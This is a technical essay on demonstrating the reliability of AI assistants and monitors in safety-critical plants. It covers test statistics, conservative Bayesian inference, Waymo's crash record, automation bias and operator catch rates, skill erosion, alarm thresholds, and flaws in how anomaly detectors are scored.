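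Designers can also avoid needing such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, a large but feasible number. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 even though it recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

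### Conservative Bayesian methods

Aircraft software does enter service, so regulators evidently accept evidence other than testing. Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to quantify that evidence. Ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people could honestly do. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can justify, and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

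Bloomfield and Rushby describe what this achieves. If conventional assurance has made engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, then after n failure-free hours they can expect about 10n more. A simple version of the calculation shows why. The engineers cannot say what the failure rate would be in the remaining 5% of cases, so the method picks the rate that most damages the forecast. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would do little harm afterwards. If x is the probability that a faulty system survives the first n hours, the probability of another 10n without a failure is

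(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The worst value of x is about 0.78, which corresponds to one failure in roughly 4n hours, and at that value the expression equals 96%. If the engineers had been only 50% confident before the test, the same calculation would give 60%, and if they had been 10% confident, it would give 16%. Their final confidence therefore depends mostly on how confident they were before the test.

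A method called bootstrapping reduces the initial testing further. A new aircraft type needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its whole life, but the few aircraft flying in the first year may need only 10⁵. With the tenfold gain, 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough to begin service, and each year of safe service would then support a longer forecast for a larger fleet.

The method suits trained models less well. Engineers can be 95% confident that a conventional system has no dangerous faults because they understand its design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for AI and conclude that AI components may not qualify for the tenfold gain. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative inference to driverless cars. It gives a more hopeful view of moderate requirements but states that the method does not solve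 all the problems of ultra-high reliability. For a model at the reactor, the owner would have to explain the basis for any strong prior belief, and good results on the supplier's own tests would hardly be enough.

### When evidence stops applying

The formula for failure-free trials assumes that engineers draw test cases from the same distribution as the cases met in use, that the trials are independent, and that the system does not change after the test. Drift, retraining and updates can undermine all three assumptions.

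Drift changes the mix of cases, which can raise the error rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose that nine in ten disturbances at the reactor are stopped pumps, which the assistant gets wrong once in 1,000 times. The rest are partly blocked lines, which it gets wrong once in 20. Its overall error rate is 0.59%, within the 1% limit. If the pipes foul and blocked lines rise to three disturbances in ten, the error rate rises to 1.57%. Retraining and updates can also make old test cases unrepresentative by extending what people use the component for. For example, if a new version also advises on start-up, operators will consult it in conditions that the old tests did not include.

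Test results are often not independent, even before the component reaches the plant. If engineers make 299 test cases by slightly varying ten recorded disturbances, and the model responds the same way to every variant of a disturbance, they have in effect only ten trials. Ten successes show only that the model fails less than 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. If engineers add failed cases to the training data and rerun the same tests, a pass may show only that the model has learned those cases. Drift can also link failures, since one ageing sensor may spoil every response for months. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* therefore includes a second unknown in its calculations, the probability that an execution fails when the previous one has failed.

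A fleet gathers evidence faster than a single plant, but its failures may still not be independent. A hundred reactors running for 30 years would accumulate the controller's 3,000 plant-years. But if they all installed the same faulty update in one week, they could all fail in the following month, and the earlier years would have given no warning.

The assumption that the system stays unchanged is the hardest to meet. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so confidence in a repaired program requires another long period without failures. On a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero. If the monitor's supplier updates it every three months, each plant has on average half a disturbance between updates, and about 2,400 plants would have to use the same version to experience 1,200 disturbances before the next update. Pan and colleagues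 call for documenting every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retesting whatever the change affects. Retraining could affect a model's response to any input. A language model may even answer the same question differently without any update.

Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful if a change is small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a compromise for driverless cars that move to a different but related environment. It gives the earlier experience less weight, adds the new experience, and applies conservative inference to the combined evidence. In a crude version for the reactor, an engineer who counted 1,200 earlier trials at half weight would need another 600 after the change. But the engineer would need a reason for choosing a half rather than a tenth, and more trials of the old version would not provide one.

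### The driverless-car record

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation uses classical statistics, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, and does not include evidence gathered before the driving begins.

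Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has now almost reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the crash reductions it published. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they are somewhat too narrow because they ignore uncertainty in the human benchmark.

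| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Even the lower ends of these intervals are large reductions, and earlier studies found similar ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% reported after 38 times that distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population. The insurance study is a partly separate check because claims do not depend on police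 reports.

Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle the question that Kalra and Paddock asked. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, that would just about show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the national average. If they had been involved in even one, the mileage would be too low to show this. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi service because it includes freeways and country roads.

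The public may expect self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby report wide acceptance of a target 100 or even 1,000 times better. Showing a death rate 100 times lower than the national average would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, roughly 200 million miles a year, that would take around 140 years.

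The crash counts are also uncertain. Many human drivers never report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report any contact that causes damage. The company raises the human injury figure to allow for this but makes no correction for serious crashes, which probably understates its advantage. On the other hand, it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the severity, and classes it as unknown if no report is available in time. With so few serious crashes, two more would reduce the improvement from 95% to 91%.

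The averages also combine types of crash with very different results. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. A city with more front-to-rear collisions and fewer intersections could see a smaller benefit. The total includes every software version that drove those miles, so it is a better measure of the service's past record than of the current version's safety.

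### Methods from conventional reliability engineering

Most industrial AI will never accumulate operating experience on the scale of 271 million miles. Pan and colleagues propose adapting the methods reliability engineers already use for equipment with limited test data. As with any reliability claim, they start with a definition of failure and a range of operating conditions. They then recommend accelerated tests, field monitoring and a record of whether repairs work.

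An accelerated test makes failures appear sooner. Engineers might test a pump by raising the pressure or running it without rest. Pan and colleagues distinguish three forms for AI: running more task cycles, supplying more difficult or corrupted inputs, and making the surroundings worse, for example with bad weather or faulty tools. At the reactor, engineers could simulate 1,000 stopped pumps and 1,000 blocked lines, although blocked lines are only a tenth of real disturbances. If the assistant failed once on the pumps and 50 times on the blocked lines, its test error rate would be 2.55%. Weighting the results by how often each disturbance occurs would give an error rate of 0.59% in service, with blocked lines causing most of the errors.

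The weighting works only if engineers know which conditions make the task difficult and how common those conditions are. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers usually know this about software, whose failures come more from particular combinations of events than from an excess of some measurable stress. They regard stress tests mainly as a debugging aid. Their view seems right for a trained model too, unless plant records give a reliable count of each kind of disturbance.

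Field monitoring needs to count opportunities to fail as well as failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found almost no trend in the number of reported driverless-vehicle incidents, but a falling trend in incidents per million miles. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage came only from California while the incidents came from several places. For a plant, the denominator might be operating hours or disturbances. Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

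The records must also distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a guard that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the guard makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that gave only the total of four failures would not show how many were dangerous. They show that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. It may be hard to tell whether a decision was right. If the guard brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked. The reactor's owner would face the same problem after every alarm that operators acted on.

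Reliability growth is the improvement that follows as engineers find and repair faults. Pan and colleagues treat retraining or a change of policy as a repair, then compare failure rates before and after it. They illustrate the method with 479 disengagements reported by four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is an occasion when a test car, in this case in California, leaves autonomous mode. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while Zoox showed no improvement. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple Poisson model would predict. After allowing for that extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change.

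A falling disengagement rate is weak evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues caution that the rate does not count dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* rejects extrapolating from it to support safety claims. If the reactor's operators rejected a smaller share of the AI's advice over time, that would be just as ambiguous.

Reliability growth also slows as a system improves, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which the total testing time after 40 failures was about 22 times the mean time to failure reached by then. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers cannot yet plot reliability growth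 for AI agents from service data. Pan and colleagues found controlled experiments with deliberately introduced faults, but no long-term field record that links agents' failures to their hours of use and software versions.

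## Assistants: advice that a person acts on

If operators at the example reactor catch 95% of the assistant's errors, the assistant can be wrong once in 100 disturbances. The catch rate depends on both the operators and the assistant, and a new model, screen or crew can change it. Engineers therefore have to test the operators and the assistant together, from the signs of a disturbance to the resulting valve position.

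A person who acts on an assistant's advice can make errors by trusting it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two errors that result. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it.

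Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which a person rejects or ignores good advice. It can also cause a runaway, although the earlier formula for the assistant left it out. If p is the probability that the advice is wrong, the fuller version is

runaways per year = disturbances per year × [p × share of wrong advice followed + (1 − p) × share of good advice rejected × chance that the operator's own response fails]

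With p at 0.01 and a catch rate of 95%, wrong advice alone causes 0.001 runaways a year, which is the whole limit. If operators also reject one good recommendation in 50, and their own response then fails one time in ten, the total rises to about 0.005 a year, or one runaway every 200 years. A more suspicious crew would catch more wrong advice but would probably reject more good advice too, so a plant has to measure both the catch rate and the rate at which operators reject good advice.

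### How well people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI supplied advice or information and a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

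People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

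Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If they are right, human checking works best where people least need the assistant. A European aviation project ran into this problem with a tool that warns pilots when a landing approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise such approaches already and know how to respond (SafeTeam Consortium, *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations*, 2025).

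Average accuracy is an imperfect guide to safety. A reactor operator who corrected the assistant's few dangerous errors but added many harmless ones would lower overall accuracy while preventing runaway reactions. The experiments also varied too much for their averages to predict how any particular plant would fare.

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found a lower threshold in a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of unreliable diagnostic aids. They estimated that when an aid is less than about 70% reliable, people perform worse on average with it than without it. That threshold would be a dangerous standard for the reactor, where an assistant that was wrong 30% of the time would allow a runaway every 33 years even if operators caught 95% of its errors.

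People can also make poor use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used a fairly accurate aid, which also showed how certain it was, to decide whether a signal was present. They combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. The same can happen with language models. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

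### Measured catch rates

Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice come closest to measuring the catch rate in the reactor formula. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

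Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flight task in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of the errors. In a second experiment, students warned about automation bias caught 57%.

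*Transparent systems, opaque results* gives a similar figure for an aid that recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants followed 56.6% of its wrong recommendations, so they rejected about 43%. They also rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

The table applies these catch rates to the reactor, on the original assumption that operators handle everything else correctly.

| People tested | Wrong advice caught | Wrong answers allowed at the reactor |
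|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 1 in 1,600 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Students with a flight aid | 35% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Users of the manoeuvring aid | 43% | 1 in 1,130 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Students warned about automation bias | 57% | 1 in 860 |
| Reactor operators, as assumed earlier | 95% | 1 in 100 |

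None of the measured rates is close to 95%. If the reactor's operators performed like the very experienced radiologists, an assistant that was wrong once in 100 times would lead to a runaway every 92 years. Showing that an assistant meets the stricter limit of one error in 1,090 would take about 3,300 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for one in 100.

The reactor's operators might do better than the radiologists, because an operator who follows bad advice can see the temperature keep rising and change course within the 20 minutes. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating gets no immediate sign of the mistake. Some bad advice would also be obviously wrong, such as closing the cooling valve on a hot reactor. But the experimenters knew the right answer and let the radiologists see good evidence, whereas a faulty sensor at the plant could mislead both the assistant and the operator.

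Several studies report much lower figures that are easy to mistake for the share of wrong advice that people follow. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice. The advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), but the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) seems to have the same problem. It reports that members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. The 9% is 143 cases among 1,592 participants. If a fifth of them had received wrong advice, nearly half of that fifth would have followed it.

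Both groups in that study rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This is evidence of under-reliance, but the comparison also depends on how much of the advice was correct, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors took part and about 70% consulted the AI. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 11.6 points,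 although the newsletter gives it as 14.

These scores do not give a catch rate either. They cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. Including doctors who never consulted the AI also makes the measured effect smaller. For a plant, the more useful finding is that the harm occurred even though the doctors had taken a 20-hour course and were free to ignore the advice.

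### Evidence from control rooms and cockpits

Catch rates for process operators are hard to find. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for formaldehyde production, which closely resembles the example plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups of 23 with different levels of support, and one group had an AI assistant. This design can show whether support improves performance. To measure a catch rate, the experimenters would have to deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how often they followed it.

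*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends ways to prevent overloads after equipment failures on a power grid. The study measured completion time, heart rate and the remaining violations of operating limits, but for only one participant, in a pilot study. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of operating a nuclear reactor affect operators' trust in language models.

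*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) used a realistic task to compare two forms of AI support for pilots, recommendations and continuous support throughout the decision process. The results challenge the common assumption that AI decision support should centre on recommendations.

### What a person needs to catch an error

To catch an AI's errors, a person needs enough time, information from a source other than the AI, the competence to judge the answer, and a reason to doubt it. The experiments raise problems with all four conditions.

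Time limits how much a person can check. Suppose a reactor operator needs 12 minutes to diagnose a disturbance unaided and six to restore the cooling. Repeating the whole diagnosis to check the assistant would save no time and leave only two of the 20 minutes spare. A shorter check has to leave something out, and other alarms may compete for the operator's attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure.

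Independent information helps only if the operator uses it. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew that the gauges were perfectly accurate, but they still followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a remote patient-monitoring experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. More accurate AI predictions improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%. Inaccurate predictions worsened their performance, even when shown alongside data that did not support the predictions. A second temperature sensor would therefore allow the reactor's operators to catch bad advice, but would not make it likely that they do.

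Competence helps, and may help more than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did the kind of task they do at work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. A trained operator responsible for a real reactor also has a strong incentive to check. Yet the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They knew that no patient would suffer for their mistakes, which may partly explain their errors.

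Operators also need to understand the assistant. Adelard expect them to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. Years of experience running a reactor would not necessarily develop this skill.

The hardest condition to meet may be that people have a reason to doubt the assistant. An assistant that is wrong once in 100 disturbances would give the reactor's operators one wrong answer every 50 years, so most operators would never see one during their careers. Experiments use far more frequent errors, such as 12 in 40 or three in six, which may make people more alert than they would be at work. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues more realistically studied the first failure after a run of correct performance.

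General suspicion is not enough either. Skitka's students believed the aid's instructions were right only 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. They needed to know which instructions to doubt. People may also defer to advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label.

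British air traffic controllers show how people can work safely with imperfect tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that they know where their tools are unreliable and have ways of working around those weaknesses. They learn this from daily use and from colleagues. The reactor's operators have less chance to learn from use, because their assistant handles only two disturbances a year. A software update could also change the assistant's weaknesses and make the operators' knowledge out of date. The air traffic assistant that SafeTeam reviewed had no way to detect drift, so its forecasts could have become less reliable without controllers knowing.

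### Skill erosion

An assistant can gradually weaken the skills that operators need to check it. In the best-known measurement of this effect, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

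The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of the fall. It also measured unaided detection, which is only part of what a person needs to catch an AI's mistake. No comparable measurement seems to exist for control-room operators. If their catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 95% to 75%, they would miss five times as many errors, and the limit on the assistant would tighten from one wrong answer in 100 to one in 500.

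The assistant may not be the main cause of lost skill at the reactor. If five crews share two disturbances a year, each crew handles one about every two and a half years, with or without AI, so they would already depend on a simulator for practice. The risk is greater if the assistant also does routine work that keeps operators familiar with the process, such as estimating how the temperature will respond to a change in flow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a similar case in air traffic control, where AI can predict aircraft trajectories so that controllers no longer have to simulate them in their heads. Controllers would also use those mental simulations to notice when a prediction looked wrong.

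### Remedies

Designers often try to help people by showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither feature significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants who were given information about how the aid worked followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations, while participants without that information followed 51.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the information helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

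An explanation is more likely to help if it gives operators something they can check. If the explanation is "Pump 2 has stopped", the reactor's operator can check whether the pump is running. A list of the model's most influential inputs gives the operator nothing to verify, and if a faulty sensor caused the error, the explanation will rely on the same faulty reading.

An assistant can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports both effects among clinicians. The increase in missed cases matters at a plant, where an operator might take the assistant's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. A message that the assistant cannot diagnose the disturbance would reduce this ambiguity, but the operator would still have to handle what is probably a difficult case without advice.

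Asking for the person's judgement before showing the advice is a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is limited. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates before seeing the advice, and their estimates later crossed the decision threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were for the worse and 29 for the better. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether the order made a difference. Recording an initial judgement at least lets a plant count how often advice improves or spoils decisions, but it takes time, and the reactor's operators have little.

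Skitka tested several simpler measures in an experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions nor adding a second crew member changed how many wrong instructions the students followed. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. None of these measures reduced omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this, since the students taught about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. For the reactor, teaching operators about automation bias would relax the limit on the assistant from about one wrong answer in 1,280 to one in 860.

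Another option is to assign the person and the AI separate parts of the task, instead of giving the person a complete answer to check. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. On average, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but the difference was not significant. At the reactor, the assistant might estimate how many minutes remain before a runaway while the operator finds the fault, so that neither depends on the other's diagnosis. The estimate would still need to be reliable, because an operator who expected 20 minutes and had 12 might act too late.

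Planted errors would reveal a poor catch rate but would not fix it. Operators would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of wrong advice. The test would have to run in a simulator, because deliberately misleading an operator during a real disturbance would be reckless. The errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, including those caused by faulty sensors, and most sessions should contain none, so that operators do not expect them. The same sessions should also record how often operators reject good advice, because a crew that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

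## Monitors: detecting faults and raising alarms

Fault detection means recognising that something in a plant is wrong, and diagnosis means identifying the fault. Prognosis means estimating how long a deteriorating part will keep working (its remaining useful life). At the example reactor, a monitor might detect that the cooling flow is too low, diagnose a stopped pump, or predict that a worn pump bearing will last another six weeks.

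Detection requires less knowledge of faults than diagnosis or prognosis. Engineers can train a model on records of normal operation to predict the cooling flow from the valve position and pump speed. The difference between predicted and measured flow gives an anomaly score, which rises when the plant departs from its usual behaviour for any reason. Diagnosis is harder because a low reading could mean a stopped pump, a blocked line or a faulty flow meter. The model needs examples or physical knowledge of each fault to tell them apart. Prognosis requires records of similar parts wearing out, which many plants lack.

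### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when the anomaly score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, because more scores from normal operation then cross it. Suppose the reactor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, centred on zero in normal operation and on five during a disturbance. The monitor checks the plant once a minute and, for simplicity, has one chance to catch each disturbance.

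| Threshold | Disturbances missed | Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | 1 in 400 | 1.4 in 100 | about 7,400 |
| 3.09 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 1,000 | about 526 |
| 4.08 | 1 in 5.6 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 12 |

The threshold in the first row meets the limit calculated earlier for a monitor whose operators notice 80% of disturbances unaided, but it produces about 20 false alarms a day. The threshold in the last row produces one false alarm a month but misses nearly a fifth of disturbances. No threshold achieves both one miss in 400 and one false alarm a month. That would require a better model or better sensors, so that the centres of the two curves were 6.9 points apart.

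### The base-rate problem

A monitor that checks for disturbances once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If two real disturbances occurred in that year and the monitor caught both, only about one alarm in 264 would be real, because disturbances are very rare compared with the number of checks (a low base rate).

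This problem does not show up in overall accuracy. If each disturbance lasts 20 minutes, the reactor is disturbed for 40 minutes a year, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.992% of the time. The monitor with 526 false alarms would be right only 99.9% of the time. If it raised one false alarm a month instead, about one alarm in seven would be real, and operators might reasonably take its alarms seriously.

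If the 526 false alarms came in runs of ten minutes rather than separately, operators would see about 53 episodes a year. Engineers can also require the score to stay above the threshold for three checks in a row. If successive errors were independent, that rule would cut false alarms to about one every 1,900 years. But a sticking valve or a faulty sensor can disturb the score for hours, so the real gain would be much smaller. The rule also delays every genuine alarm by two minutes.

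### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm that leaves too little time to respond has the same result as a miss. The operator in the earlier example needed 12 minutes to diagnose a disturbance and six to restore the cooling. To prevent a runaway after 20 minutes, an alarm must therefore sound within the first two. Waiting for three checks in a row could use up those two minutes. A monitor that also diagnosed the fault might save some of the 12 minutes if the operator could confirm the diagnosis quickly.

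Engineers should therefore count late alarms as missed. Suppose the reactor's monitor misses one disturbance in 1,000, and one in 100 of its alarms comes too late. Its effective miss rate is about 1.1%. With 0.4 disturbances a year that operators would not notice unaided, the reactor would have a runaway about once every 230 years.

A fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022 shows how little time operators can have to respond to a fault. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed from a tower into a drum in the refinery's fuel gas system. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the naphtha reached a furnace about 11 minutes after it began to enter the drum. A coordinator ordered the refinery to shut down seven minutes after that, which was too late. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance, *Lead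 Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021), allows an operator about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. On that basis, even an alarm as the overflow began would have left only about a minute to spare.

### How researchers score anomaly detectors

Researchers usually compare anomaly detectors on benchmarks, which are recorded signals with the anomalies already marked. A common score is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged points that are anomalous, with recall, the share of anomalous points that the detector flags:

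F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For years, many studies also used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it. The reasoning, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is that one correct alert lets an operator examine the signal and find the rest of the anomaly. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same predictions.

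Point adjustment can also make random guessing look accurate. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows, in theory and by experiment, that random scores can match the best published methods after adjustment. Suppose a tenth of a signal is anomalous, in stretches of 100 points, and a detector flags 2% of all points at random. Its recall is 2% and its precision 10%, so its F1 is about 0.03. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one point in each stretch. Point adjustment then counts every point in those stretches as detected, which raises recall to 87%, precision to 83% and F1 to about 0.85.

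Point adjustment also ignores lead time. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which early and late detections of the same anomaly both get perfect adjusted recall. At the reactor, an alarm in the first minute would score the same as one in the nineteenth. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes stricter versions that credit a detection only within the first few time steps. These would suit a plant better if engineers based the cut-off on the time operators need to respond.

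Researchers have since proposed replacement scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 of them by comparing random detectors with six real ones on 250 signals from a public archive, and then on five other benchmarks. On the archive, a single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of signals under any replacement score. The best of 41 random attempts came that close on 98% of signals under affiliation-F1, a score that gives credit for flagging points near an anomaly, but on only 6% to 14% under most scores based on precision. Random guessing cannot raise precision much above the share of points that are anomalous, which was typically 0.34% in this archive.

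Lyu's study is a single-author preprint, and its results depend partly on how good the six real detectors were. Still, it gives plant owners a reason to ask suppliers how many versions or runs they tried before reporting the best one.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) lists four problems with the benchmarks: anomalies that are too easy to find, unrealistically frequent anomalies, wrong labels, and run-to-failure bias, in which anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording. In the paper, a single line of code reproduced much of one neural network's reported success.

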